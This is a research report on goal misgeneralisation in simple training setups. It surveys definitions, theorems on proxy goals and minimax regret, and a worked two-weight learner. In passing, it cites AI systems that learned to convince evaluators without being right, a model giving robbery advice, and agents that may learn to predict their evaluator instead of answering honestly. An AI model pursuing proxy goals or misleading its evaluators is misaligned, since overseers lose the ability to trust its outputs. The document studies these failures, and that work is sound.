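# Minimal conditions for goal misgeneralisation in simple training setups

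## What goal misgeneralisation is, and what would count as a minimal condition

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, using only levels with a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

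The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which it acts, receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns what it does. The training distribution is the set of levels used in training, together with how often each kind appears. Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a change in what the agent encounters. The intended goal is the one that the reward expresses and the designers want the agent to pursue, here "get the coin". "Run to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. While the coin sits at the end of every level, both goals earn the same reward, so we cannot tell from the agent's training scores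 which one it follows.

### The definition and its boundaries

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralised if, after the shift, the agent earns low reward, still acts capably, and appears to optimise some reward other than the one it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system and added a requirement that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to achieve that goal. If the coin now lay on a ledge that the agent could reach only after long retraining, running past it would not count as a failure of goals under this definition. The agent's behaviour only has to amount to doing some other task well, so the agent need not represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire.

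Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a stricter definition. Their agent must be optimal throughout training and then, in new situations, be optimal for some other goal while performing very badly on the original one. Taken literally, this excludes an agent that met a few moved coins in training, missed them, and lost a little reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, include such agents because they require only approximately optimal performance in training. The word "low" is also imprecise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward, and that Shah and colleagues set no formal reference value, though they compare the agent with a random policy in two of their examples. Any figure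 for how often the failure happens therefore depends on the choice of cut-off.

The failure most similar to goal misgeneralisation is capability failure, in which an agent in a new situation gets stuck or acts without competence towards any goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a three-dimensional world where an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, a bot that took the correct route often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the bot for one that took a wrong route, the agent capably followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. It did worse than if it had stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored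 0 or 1.

Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the training reward itself favours something the designer did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. It scores well under misspecification but poorly under goal misgeneralisation, where the agent is pursuing something else.

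That test is easy to apply in a game, where the reward is code that anyone can run on the new levels. It is harder to apply when the reward came from people. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store although its developers had tuned it to be harmless. Perhaps it had learned the goal of giving informative answers from innocuous questions. But the developers had also told their human raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. An online essay, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, proposes to classify by cause instead, asking whether incorrect training rewards or the learner's inductive biases were mainly responsible. An inductive bias is what makes a learner settle on one solution among several that fit its training equally well. Both causes can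 operate together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. This is a good reason to look for minimal conditions in toy setups, where the reward is clearly correct.

Mesa-optimisation is the third related concept. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a learned system that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Such a system could misgeneralise. In their example, an agent trained to reach doors that are all red looks for red things when the doors are blue. But Hubinger and colleagues also say that image classifiers do not, in general, perform optimisation, and Shah and colleagues count an image classifier as a case of goal misgeneralisation. After training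 in which every wolf stood in snow, it labelled an image "wolf" when it contained snow and "husky" when it did not. If both are right, goal misgeneralisation does not require internal search.

### The two prerequisites

Langosco and colleagues propose two things that must hold before goal misgeneralisation can arise:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
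2. Some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it (or correlates much less) after the shift.

They include the first condition because reinforcement learning in a monotonous environment tends to produce memorised sequences of actions, which break under any change. They include the second because the agent, by assumption, earns high reward in training, so whatever goal it pursues must correlate with the intended one there. They call both conditions necessary but "by no means sufficient", because even together they don't guarantee that the agent ends up with the proxy.

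The second condition follows from the definition, so no experiment could overturn it. The first is an empirical claim about a family of algorithms, and it does not hold in general. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that uses no deep learning. The program scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. It learns by searching for weights that reproduce the user's two past choices, both of which were non-stop flights chosen over alternatives with a stop. Weights of −1, −5 and −3, which reflect the user's real tastes, fit those choices. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also fit, but they give higher scores to expensive flights and night flights. With the second set, the assistant books the worst flight on the next list.

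Goal misgeneralisation requires skill that survives the shift. Deep reinforcement learners usually acquire that skill through varied training. Here the programmer built it in, so the learner has it even though two examples are not a diverse training set.

Langosco and colleagues consider both prerequisites easy to meet, since most real tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. So they expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias. They predict that agents will tend to learn a proxy if it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it relies on simpler features or because it is denser, meaning that signs of progress come more often.

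### Possible, actual, necessary

Shah and colleagues seem at first to disagree about sufficiency. In one of their gridworlds (small worlds of square cells), an agent gains reward by collecting apples, loses reward when a monster hits it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes so short that monsters were almost always present. They write that an agent that always prefers shields to apples would do well in that training, and that this is "sufficient to make goal misgeneralization possible". They grant that training still contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, because the agent was sometimes rewarded for eating apples and never for picking up a shield.

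The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of sufficiency. Suppose F is the set of policies that fit the training well enough for training to end on them, and M is the set of policies that misgeneralise after a given shift. A condition is *sufficient for possibility* if it guarantees that F and M overlap. It is *sufficient for occurrence* if it guarantees that training produces a policy in M, always or with some stated probability p. Shah and colleagues claim sufficiency for possibility, while Langosco and colleagues deny sufficiency for occurrence. Later in their paper, Shah and colleagues say that their approach does not predict which goal training will yield.

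To show that goal misgeneralisation is possible, it is enough to find one policy that does well in training but pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, even if nobody trained it. A programmer could write "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" by hand, then check that it collects every coin in the training levels and misses coins elsewhere. A proof that such a policy must exist establishes possibility for a whole class of setups. Abdel Sadek and colleagues aim for this kind of result, and they say explicitly that they characterise possibility and do not model inductive bias. Such a result does not determine p, the probability that training produces such a policy. It does not even show that p is above zero, since the training algorithm may never reach a given policy, even one that fits the training perfectly. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a training strategy that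 may output any agent capable enough in training, and they correctly conclude only that it *may* output one with the wrong goal.

Showing that goal misgeneralisation occurs requires training runs or a proof about the path a particular algorithm follows. One run that goes wrong shows that its probability, p, is above zero for that setup. Estimating p requires many runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements such as the starting weights. It also requires setups chosen without regard to whether they go wrong, and few published results use such setups. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so those examples are poor evidence of how likely it is.

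Langosco and colleagues write that when training leaves the goal underspecified, goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases do not match the intended behaviour. This is a sufficient condition, but an almost uninformative one, because a bias that does not match the intended behaviour is just a bias that leads the learner to something else. The condition is useful only if an observer can identify the bias before seeing the result. That may be possible. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a single object in a maze and then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. The training objective did not constrain those choices, yet they were orderly, which suggests that there is a regular bias to measure.

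To test whether a condition is necessary, the experimenter removes it, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the failure disappears. If the failure only becomes rarer, the condition contributes to it but is not necessary. If the failure disappears in every run, the condition is necessary in that setup, but another setup may still produce the failure without it, as the flight-booking program does without varied training. Showing that a condition is necessary in all setups requires a proof or an argument from the definitions.

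Philosophers of causation call a combination of factors minimally sufficient for an effect when it is sufficient and no smaller selection from those factors is. *Causal minimality in the Boolean approach to causal inference* attributes this requirement to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. An effect may have several such combinations, and a factor needed in one may be absent from another. So there may be no single list of minimal conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The list may differ between a deep network in a maze and a program with three weights, and in each case fewer conditions may be needed to make misgeneralisation possible than to make it happen.

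One candidate is optimisation pressure alone, the push of training towards behaviour that scores higher. If two policies earn exactly the same reward in every training situation, this pressure can't select between them, so inductive bias or chance determines which one the agent learns. If training includes some distinguishing cases, where pursuing the proxy scores worse on the intended goal than the best behaviour would, the pressure is towards the intended goal, even if only weakly. The reward doesn't push the agent towards the proxy in either case, so any tendency to pursue it must come from something else, such as the learner's biases or the limits on how long and how well it trains.

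### Two kinds of diversity

Diverse training is both the first prerequisite for goal misgeneralisation and the usual remedy for it, but "diverse" means something different in each case.

Training levels can vary in layout or in ways that separate the two goals. CoinRun generates its levels by algorithm, so the agent keeps meeting new arrangements of platforms and enemies and has to learn general skills because it cannot rely on memorising levels. To learn the goal, it needs variety that separates the two goals, such as coins in different places. Langosco and colleagues say that variety of layout does not prevent the failure and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". If anything, variety of layout helps cause goal misgeneralisation, because an agent without robust skills would have got stuck.

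Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the second kind precise. They imagine a mouse in a maze, with "go to the cheese" as the intended goal and "go to the corner" as the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than C. Non-distinguishing levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally, so adding more mazes with cheese in the corner does not help. Moving the cheese out of the corner does not always make a level distinguishing. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, a mouse taking the shortest route to the corner still eats it as soon as any mouse could.

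Later papers have blurred the two. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, summarise the prerequisites as training that is not diverse enough or the existence of a proxy. This reverses the first condition and replaces "and" with "or". Presumably they meant diversity that separates the goals, but then their first condition is hardly distinct from their second. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes the failure to "training on a limited amount of data", which wrongly suggests that more data of the same kind would fix it.

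The goal-separating kind is also much harder to supply on purpose, because the designer has to know, or happen to find, which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user liked to meet friends in restaurants. Its training could have covered any number of friends, dates and restaurants without including a single example from a pandemic.

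## What has been proved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues quantify the goal-separating kind of diversity and prove that when training contains too little of it, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still count as well trained. In their idealised setting, there are finitely many levels, the policy can depend on the level, and any rule for choosing actions counts as a policy. The mathematics does not represent a neural network or a learning algorithm, which keeps the proofs short but limits what they can establish.

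### How much a proxy-seeker loses in training

In the mouse example, the mouse should go to the cheese but might go to the corner. Its return is the total reward from a level, with later rewards counting for less, and the theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. In a non-distinguishing level, a mouse that pursues the corner optimally still gets the best possible return on the cheese. In a level that is distinguishing by a margin C, some optimal way of pursuing the corner gives a return on the cheese that is more than C below the best possible. For example, if each extra step shrinks the reward for the cheese by 1% and the cheese is 20 steps away, the best return is 0.99^19, or about 0.83. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets 0, so the level is distinguishing for any C below about 0.83.

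The theorem needs three more quantities:

- α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing by the margin C. All the other training levels are non-distinguishing.
- β is the same share in deployment, and it is larger than α.
- ε is the approximation threshold. A policy counts as trained if its average return in training is within ε of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues include this slack because real training has finite optimisation power and does not always reach the exact optimum.

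Theorem 1 is about ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries to maximise average return over a fixed training distribution. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, but in deployment it pursues the proxy optimally and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal.

The proof constructs this policy explicitly. In each distinguishing level, the mouse pursues the corner in a way that loses more than C, which the definition guarantees is possible. In every other level, it pursues the corner in any optimal way. The mouse can see which level it is in, so a single policy can do both. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, because pursuing the corner optimally there is also an optimal way to get the cheese. On the distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore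 at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose α = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and β = 1. Out of 1,000 training levels, 980 have the cheese in the corner and 20 have it elsewhere. The corner-seeking mouse matches the best policy on the 980. Even if it scores zero on the other 20, its average falls by at most 0.02, well within the 0.05 that the threshold allows. In deployment, every level is distinguishing. If C is 0.8, the mouse falls short by more than 0.8 out of a maximum possible score of 1.

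The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof assumes the mouse incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every distinguishing level. If its average loss on those levels is L, it passes whenever αL ≤ ε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, it would pass with up to 10% distinguishing levels. So a designer who has raised α above ε can't conclude that training has excluded the proxy.

Stronger optimisation means a smaller ε. If the best return is 0.83 on each of the 20 distinguishing levels and the mouse gets nothing there, its average loss is 0.0166, so it no longer qualifies once ε falls below that. But if α = 0, as in CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end, the theorem holds even for ε = 0. A policy can then be exactly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy in deployment, and further optimisation on the same levels cannot exclude it.

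### Training against the worst case

Average return barely penalises pursuing the proxy because it multiplies a large loss by a small α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider a different objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the difference between a policy's return in a level and the highest return any policy could get there. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximises the policy's expected regret, and training looks for the policy that minimises this maximum. Theorem 2 shows that any policy whose maximum expected regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best return on the intended goal, whatever mix of the available levels it meets in deployment.

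The theorem holds because the deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so a policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees its level can act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in deployment. In the worked example, the adversary would fill training with levels where the cheese is out of the corner, and the mouse's regret would rise from at most 0.02 to more than 0.8. A mouse that pursued the corner in every level would still meet the theorem's condition as long as its regret never exceeded ε.

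It matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimising return, because some mazes have no path to the cheese. Every policy gets 0 in these mazes, so an adversary that minimises return could always pick one and would learn nothing about the mouse. Regret is also zero there, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to pick them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that maximising the worst-case return can permit goal misgeneralisation when the best possible return in some levels is low.

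Theorem 2 assumes that training can use distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward correctly favours the intended goal in those levels. Nobody has to know the proxy in advance, but if the simulator can only produce levels with the cheese in the corner, the adversary has no distinguishing levels to choose. The social assistant from the previous section has the same problem because it was trained entirely before the pandemic. The assumption about reward is also demanding, since reward functions are most likely to contain mistakes in unusual situations, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge.

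The guarantee also weakens if the policy cannot see everything about its level. Suppose two levels look the same to the mouse, with cheese behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse can open only one door. If the cheese is worth 1, the best it can do is choose at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in both. Now add a level that the mouse can recognise, with the cheese out of the corner. The mouse could give up half the available return there without making its worst case any worse, so the objective does not require it to do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound for such cases that adds this slack to ε, and they suggest that refining the objective could remove it. If the adversary finds only approximately the worst mix, the bound loosens in proportion to the adversary's error.

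They also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must have worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. Low worst-case regret is therefore necessary for protection against all shifts at once, though not against a single shift. Meeting this objective requires near-optimal behaviour in every level the simulator can produce. The theorem does not show how to achieve this, and existing methods sometimes fell short in experiments.

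### When training cannot separate the goals at all

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for training that contains no evidence against the wrong goal. Their Lemma 1 uses two definitions. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some distribution inside or outside training, every policy optimal for Ũ is "very suboptimal" for U, a term they don't quantify.

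In the framework, an agent has a policy for each distribution it might face. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each distribution in the set is optimal. Suppose that a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable in training, and that training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ. Then, by the lemma, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises.

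The proof considers an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Ambiguity makes this agent optimal for U throughout training, so the strategy may output it. Divergence means that there is a distribution on which the agent does very badly by U. That distribution must lie outside training, because the two objectives have the same optimal policies in training.

The proof uses only half of the ambiguity condition, because it needs every policy that is optimal for Ũ in training to be optimal for U, but not the reverse. For example, a maze might have two pieces of cheese at equal distances from the mouse, one of them in the corner, with the episode ending once the mouse eats either. Both routes are optimal for "get cheese", but only one is optimal for "go to the corner". This maze is not ambiguous by the definition of Friedl and colleagues, yet a corner-seeking mouse scores as well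 in it as a cheese-seeking one. The maze is non-distinguishing in the sense of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose condition requires less because it is one-way.

Friedl and colleagues, however, set a stricter condition for divergence. If a wall seals off the corner and the cheese is elsewhere, no policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good at reaching it. The level is distinguishing because some of these policies ignore the cheese, but it does not establish substantial divergence because others eat it. Lemma 1 therefore describes a failure that occurs under every optimal policy for the wrong goal, while Theorem 1 identifies one harmful way of pursuing that goal.

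The "may" in the lemma means only that the developers can't rule the outcome out. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A strategy that would never produce the misgeneralising agent still counts as indifferent if the developers have no grounds for excluding that possibility. If they knew more about the learner's inductive bias, the lemma's premise could therefore fail even with the same training data. Friedl and colleagues use the lemma mainly to show that an agent trained on correct evaluations may learn to predict its evaluator rather than to answer honestly.

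### What good behaviour in training fixes elsewhere

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer who has recorded an agent's actions and their outcomes throughout training can infer about its choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent has a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and picks the action that the model predicts will score highest. They also assume that the model is correct about the effect of every action in the training environment.

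Even this does not settle what the agent will do. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and there are five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have a certain blood pressure in training. A second drug later gives that blood pressure to everyone. Here are the recovery rates that two different world models predict:

| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
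| Training, either model | 40% | 60% |
| After the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| After the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

Models A and B make the same predictions about everything observed in training. They differ only on what would happen to the other three types of patient if their blood pressure changed, which is never observed in training. An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0, although both have the goal of helping the patient recover.

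Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule an action out. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when two training probabilities sum to more than 1: the probability that a patient on treatment 1 has the relevant blood pressure and recovers, and the probability that a patient on treatment 0 has that blood pressure and does not recover. The sum here is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the corresponding sum for treatment 1 is 0.2, so the observer can rule out neither. Because treatment does not affect blood pressure, neither probability in each sum can exceed the share of patients with that blood pressure. More than half of the training cases would therefore need to have that blood pressure before any pattern of outcomes could rule out a treatment.

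Training in several environments tightens these limits. Information about the new environment can also help, but if the observer and the AI know only that some part of the environment has changed, the observer cannot rule out any action, however well the AI did in training.

These results assume that the agent's goal is the outcome the observer recorded. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a proxy. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, the observer can infer nothing about the agent's choices in a new environment. Knowing that the two were linked in training helps a little. In one example, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, according to the agent's own model, can range from −1 to 1. If the agent's goal is recovery, the observer can conclude from the training record only that this advantage is at least −0.4. If the goal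 is instead the agent's own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded outcome is good, the minimum falls to −0.64. With no known link, the minimum is −1, which rules nothing out.

Friedl and colleagues say that this analysis covers only proxies that remain correlated with the true objective under the shift. That seems too restrictive, because Bellot and colleagues state that they don't need to know how the proxy and the true objective are related outside training, and the figure of −0.64 follows from the 90% link in training alone.

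Their result also makes goal misgeneralisation harder to diagnose. If model A is true and the AI has model B, it will choose a treatment with a 20% recovery rate over one with an 80% rate. Someone who saw only its choices might conclude that it had learned a bad goal, when it had the right goal and a false belief about blood pressure. Proofs about goals usually exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent acts optimally for some goal in the new environment.

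### Why the proofs stop at possibility

Theorem 1 and Lemma 1 both show that some policy that fits training has the wrong goal, but they do not determine p, the probability that training produces such a policy. For example, in the same maze with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, one learner might always settle on the cheese-seeking policy (p = 0) and another might always settle on the corner-seeking policy (p = 1). The premises of Theorem 1 hold for both learners because they concern only the levels, the goals and the threshold. Those premises alone therefore cannot narrow down p at all.

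Other policies are acceptable too. A mouse that eats the cheese in the corner and stands still in every other level also loses at most 0.02. This is a capability failure, and Theorem 1 permits it as well as goal misgeneralisation. The corner-seeking mouse is the more worrying possibility because we expect a network trained on many mazes to learn to navigate in general. This expectation concerns inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

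Counting the solutions would not give p either, because learners do not pick among them at random. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove for one simple learner that the starting point can affect which of several equally rewarded policies it learns.

To get from possibility to occurrence, a theory has to include the learner. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, do this for an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its confidence over many policies and revises it as it sees more episodes. They prove that its confidence concentrates according to a trade-off between regret and complexity. To a first approximation, after n episodes the learner favours the policies for which

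nG + λ log n

is smallest. G is the policy's average regret in training, and λ is a measure of complexity that depends on how precisely the learner has to set its parameters to keep regret low.

This formula predicts which policy the learner will favour within the slack that Theorem 1 allows. Suppose the corner-seeking policy has 0.02 more regret than the cheese-seeking one but a λ that is lower by 5. The learner then favours the corner while 0.02n is less than 5 log n, which is up to about 1,900 episodes, and favours the cheese after that. If the two policies have equal regret because training contains no distinguishing levels, the learner favours the simpler one however long training lasts. Given this learner and a simpler proxy, goal misgeneralisation would be expected, not merely possible.

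Elliott and colleagues tested the general pattern by training a network in a gridworld where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. For part of its training, the agent therefore behaved much like the corner-seeking mouse, even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes, and further training corrected this. The experiment supports the Bayesian learner as a partial model of deep reinforcement learning, but nobody has proved that gradient descent follows the same rule. The formula also cannot predict which goal a network will learn until someone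 works out which of the two policies is simpler for that network.

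## The smallest learner that picks the wrong goal

It is hard to work out which of two policies is simpler for a network with millions of weights, but a learner with two weights is small enough to analyse by hand. The following example is original to this report.

### Two weights and two doors

A learner chooses between two doors, one of which has a reward of 1 behind it. It sees two signals. The true signal has strength b and always points to the rewarded door. The proxy signal has strength a and also points to the rewarded door throughout training. A signal's strength is the size of the number the learner receives, so a large patch of colour might be a stronger signal than a small one.

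The learner has one weight for each signal, and both weights start at zero. To score a door, it multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results, counting a signal as negative if it points to the other door. The probability that it picks a door with score s is 1/(1 + e^−s), so at a score of 0 it is equally likely to pick either door.

Training uses exact gradient ascent on expected reward, which here equals P, the probability of picking the rewarded door. "Exact" means that the algorithm computes the direction of steepest increase instead of estimating it from sampled choices. That direction is

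P(1 − P) × (a, b).

The factor P(1 − P) is the same for both weights, so every step adds a multiple of (a, b) to the weights. Since they start at zero, they always equal k(a, b) for some k that grows with training. The score for the rewarded door is then k(a² + b²) in training. In a conflict case, where the proxy points to the wrong door, it is k(b² − a²).

Suppose the proxy is twice as strong as the true signal, with a = 2 and b = 1. When k reaches 1, the score is 5 in training and −3 in conflict. The learner therefore succeeds in 99.3% of training cases but follows the proxy to the wrong door in 95.3% of conflict cases. If we swap the strengths, so that a = 1 and b = 2, the training score is still 5 but the conflict score is +3, and the learner succeeds in 95.3% of conflict cases.

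Both learners have the same reward, the same algorithm and the same perfect correlation between the signals. Optimisation pressure and a correlated proxy are therefore not sufficient for goal misgeneralisation, even together. The relative strength of the signals determines the outcome because of this learner's inductive bias, which is to start with weights at zero and strengthen each one in proportion to its signal.

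The reward doesn't require this outcome. With a = 2 and b = 1, weights of 0 for the proxy and 5 for the true signal also score 5 in training, and they succeed in 99.3% of cases both in training and in conflict. Gradient ascent from zero never reaches these weights. More training lowers success in conflict cases, because k keeps growing. At k = 2, success is 99.995% in training and 0.2% in conflict.

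The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggested that agents adopt simpler goals because more settings of the weights encode them. A commenter replied that the order of learning may matter more, and asked what determines the relative gradients from small starting weights. The two ideas imply different results here. About 30% of the weight directions that favour the rewarded door in training also favour it in conflict. A learner that chose at random among all the directions that favour it in training would therefore sometimes get the right goal, but gradient ascent from zero never does.

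The learner has a goal only in a weak sense. It makes one choice and stops, so it never plans a route or recovers from a setback, and "follow the proxy" describes its behaviour completely. The example is still useful because the same mechanism may operate inside larger agents. Brown and Young, for instance, use a similar model to predict the choices of their maze agents.

### A few conflict cases in training

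Now suppose that 2% of the training cases become conflict cases once the learner has reached k = 1 with a = 2 and b = 1. The reward is still correct, and these cases count against the proxy. The learner's average success is 97.4%, so with the earlier threshold of 0.05 it would also pass the approximate test of good training in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem.

The effect depends on what training maximises. Ordinary classification minimises the log-loss, −log P, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The table compares the two objectives' average push on each weight over the new mix of cases.

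| Push | Expected reward | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| On the proxy weight, from agreeing cases | +0.0130 | +0.0131 |
| On the proxy weight, from conflict cases | −0.0018 | −0.0381 |
| On the proxy weight, total | +0.0112 | −0.0250 |
| On the true weight, total | +0.0074 | +0.0256 |

Training on expected reward still raises the proxy weight, while training on log-loss lowers it. Expected reward also raises the true weight, but not enough to compensate, so success in conflict cases keeps falling.

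The difference comes from an extra factor of P: each case pushes on the weights in proportion to P(1 − P) under expected reward and to 1 − P under log-loss. In the agreeing cases P is close to 1, so the two pushes are almost equal. In the conflict cases P is 0.047, which gives 0.045 under expected reward and 0.953 under log-loss, about 21 times as much. The learner almost never picks the rewarded door in these cases, and slightly raising such a small probability adds little to expected reward. At this point in training, conflicts would have to make up about 13% of cases before expected reward began to lower the proxy weight, compared with 0.7% under log-loss.

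Research on language models has found the same contrast. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that expected reward is only the first term in a series expansion of the log-likelihood, and that the terms it omits matter most when success is rare. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares maximum likelihood with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for raising expected reward, in a small choice problem with two rewarded actions. REINFORCE gives a much larger update to the action the learner already prefers than to the unlikely one.

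Training on expected reward delays the correction in the two-door example but does not prevent it. When steps are very small and 2% of cases are conflicts, the success rate on those cases first falls to about 2%, then climbs back to 50% after about 40 times as much training as the learner needed to reach k = 1. With log-loss, starting from the same weights, recovery to 50% takes only about twice as much. A designer who stopped training when the average score levelled off could easily miss the slower recovery.

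### A learner that cannot generalise

Suppose we replace the two weights with a lookup table that stores a separate preference for every combination of signals. Training fills in only the two entries where the signals agree. The other two stay at zero because the signals never conflict during training, so the learner chooses at random when they conflict later.

The lookup table's failure is a capability failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish capability failure from goal misgeneralisation in their experiments by also scoring agents on the proxy goal, which they never use in training. Low reward with a high proxy score indicates that the agent is still competent. In conflict cases, the two-weight learner scores 95.3% on the proxy and the lookup table scores 50%.

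Goal misgeneralisation therefore requires some generalisation between situations, because training has to affect what the learner does in situations that were not in training. The lookup table is also safer when conflicts do appear in training. Each entry learns only from its own cases, so the 98% of cases that favour the proxy cannot outweigh the 2% that don't.

A learner that shares weights between situations can still fail to generalise. If the two signals are equally strong, the conflict score k(b² − a²) is zero for every k, so the two-weight learner also chooses at random. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) proves a related result for learners that steer a physical system by multiplying its state by a matrix of weights. Without enough exploration, nothing they learn carries over to starting states absent from training. If the system is built so that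 training visits every direction of the state space, the learned behaviour does carry over, sometimes perfectly.

### Simple features first

Most theory about why gradient descent produces models that rely on one signal rather than another concerns image classifiers. Researchers call the unwanted signal a shortcut or spurious feature, and the intended one the core feature.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) made simplicity bias precise by measuring a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. In the paper's simplest dataset, the first coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. On the second coordinate, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. Either coordinate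 alone predicts the label perfectly, and all the others are noise.

They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, almost certainly relies on the first coordinate. The weights on the second barely change during training. Because the proof follows a particular algorithm from its starting weights, it shows that this setup is sufficient for misgeneralisation to occur, though in a classifier and not an agent.

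In one of their experiments, each image stacked a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, on a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on their accuracy. When trained on the photographs alone, one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while several complex features always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data.

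Two results from 2026 qualify this account. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a harder core feature, where the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. A third input is a shortcut that usually matches the label. They trained both layers of the network on fresh examples at every step, so it could not memorise a training set. They proved that the network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially at first, and that the core feature then stays suppressed because the network already classifies most examples confidently. After enough training to have learned the core feature if there were no shortcut, the network is right on almost every example where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on almost every example where it doesn't.

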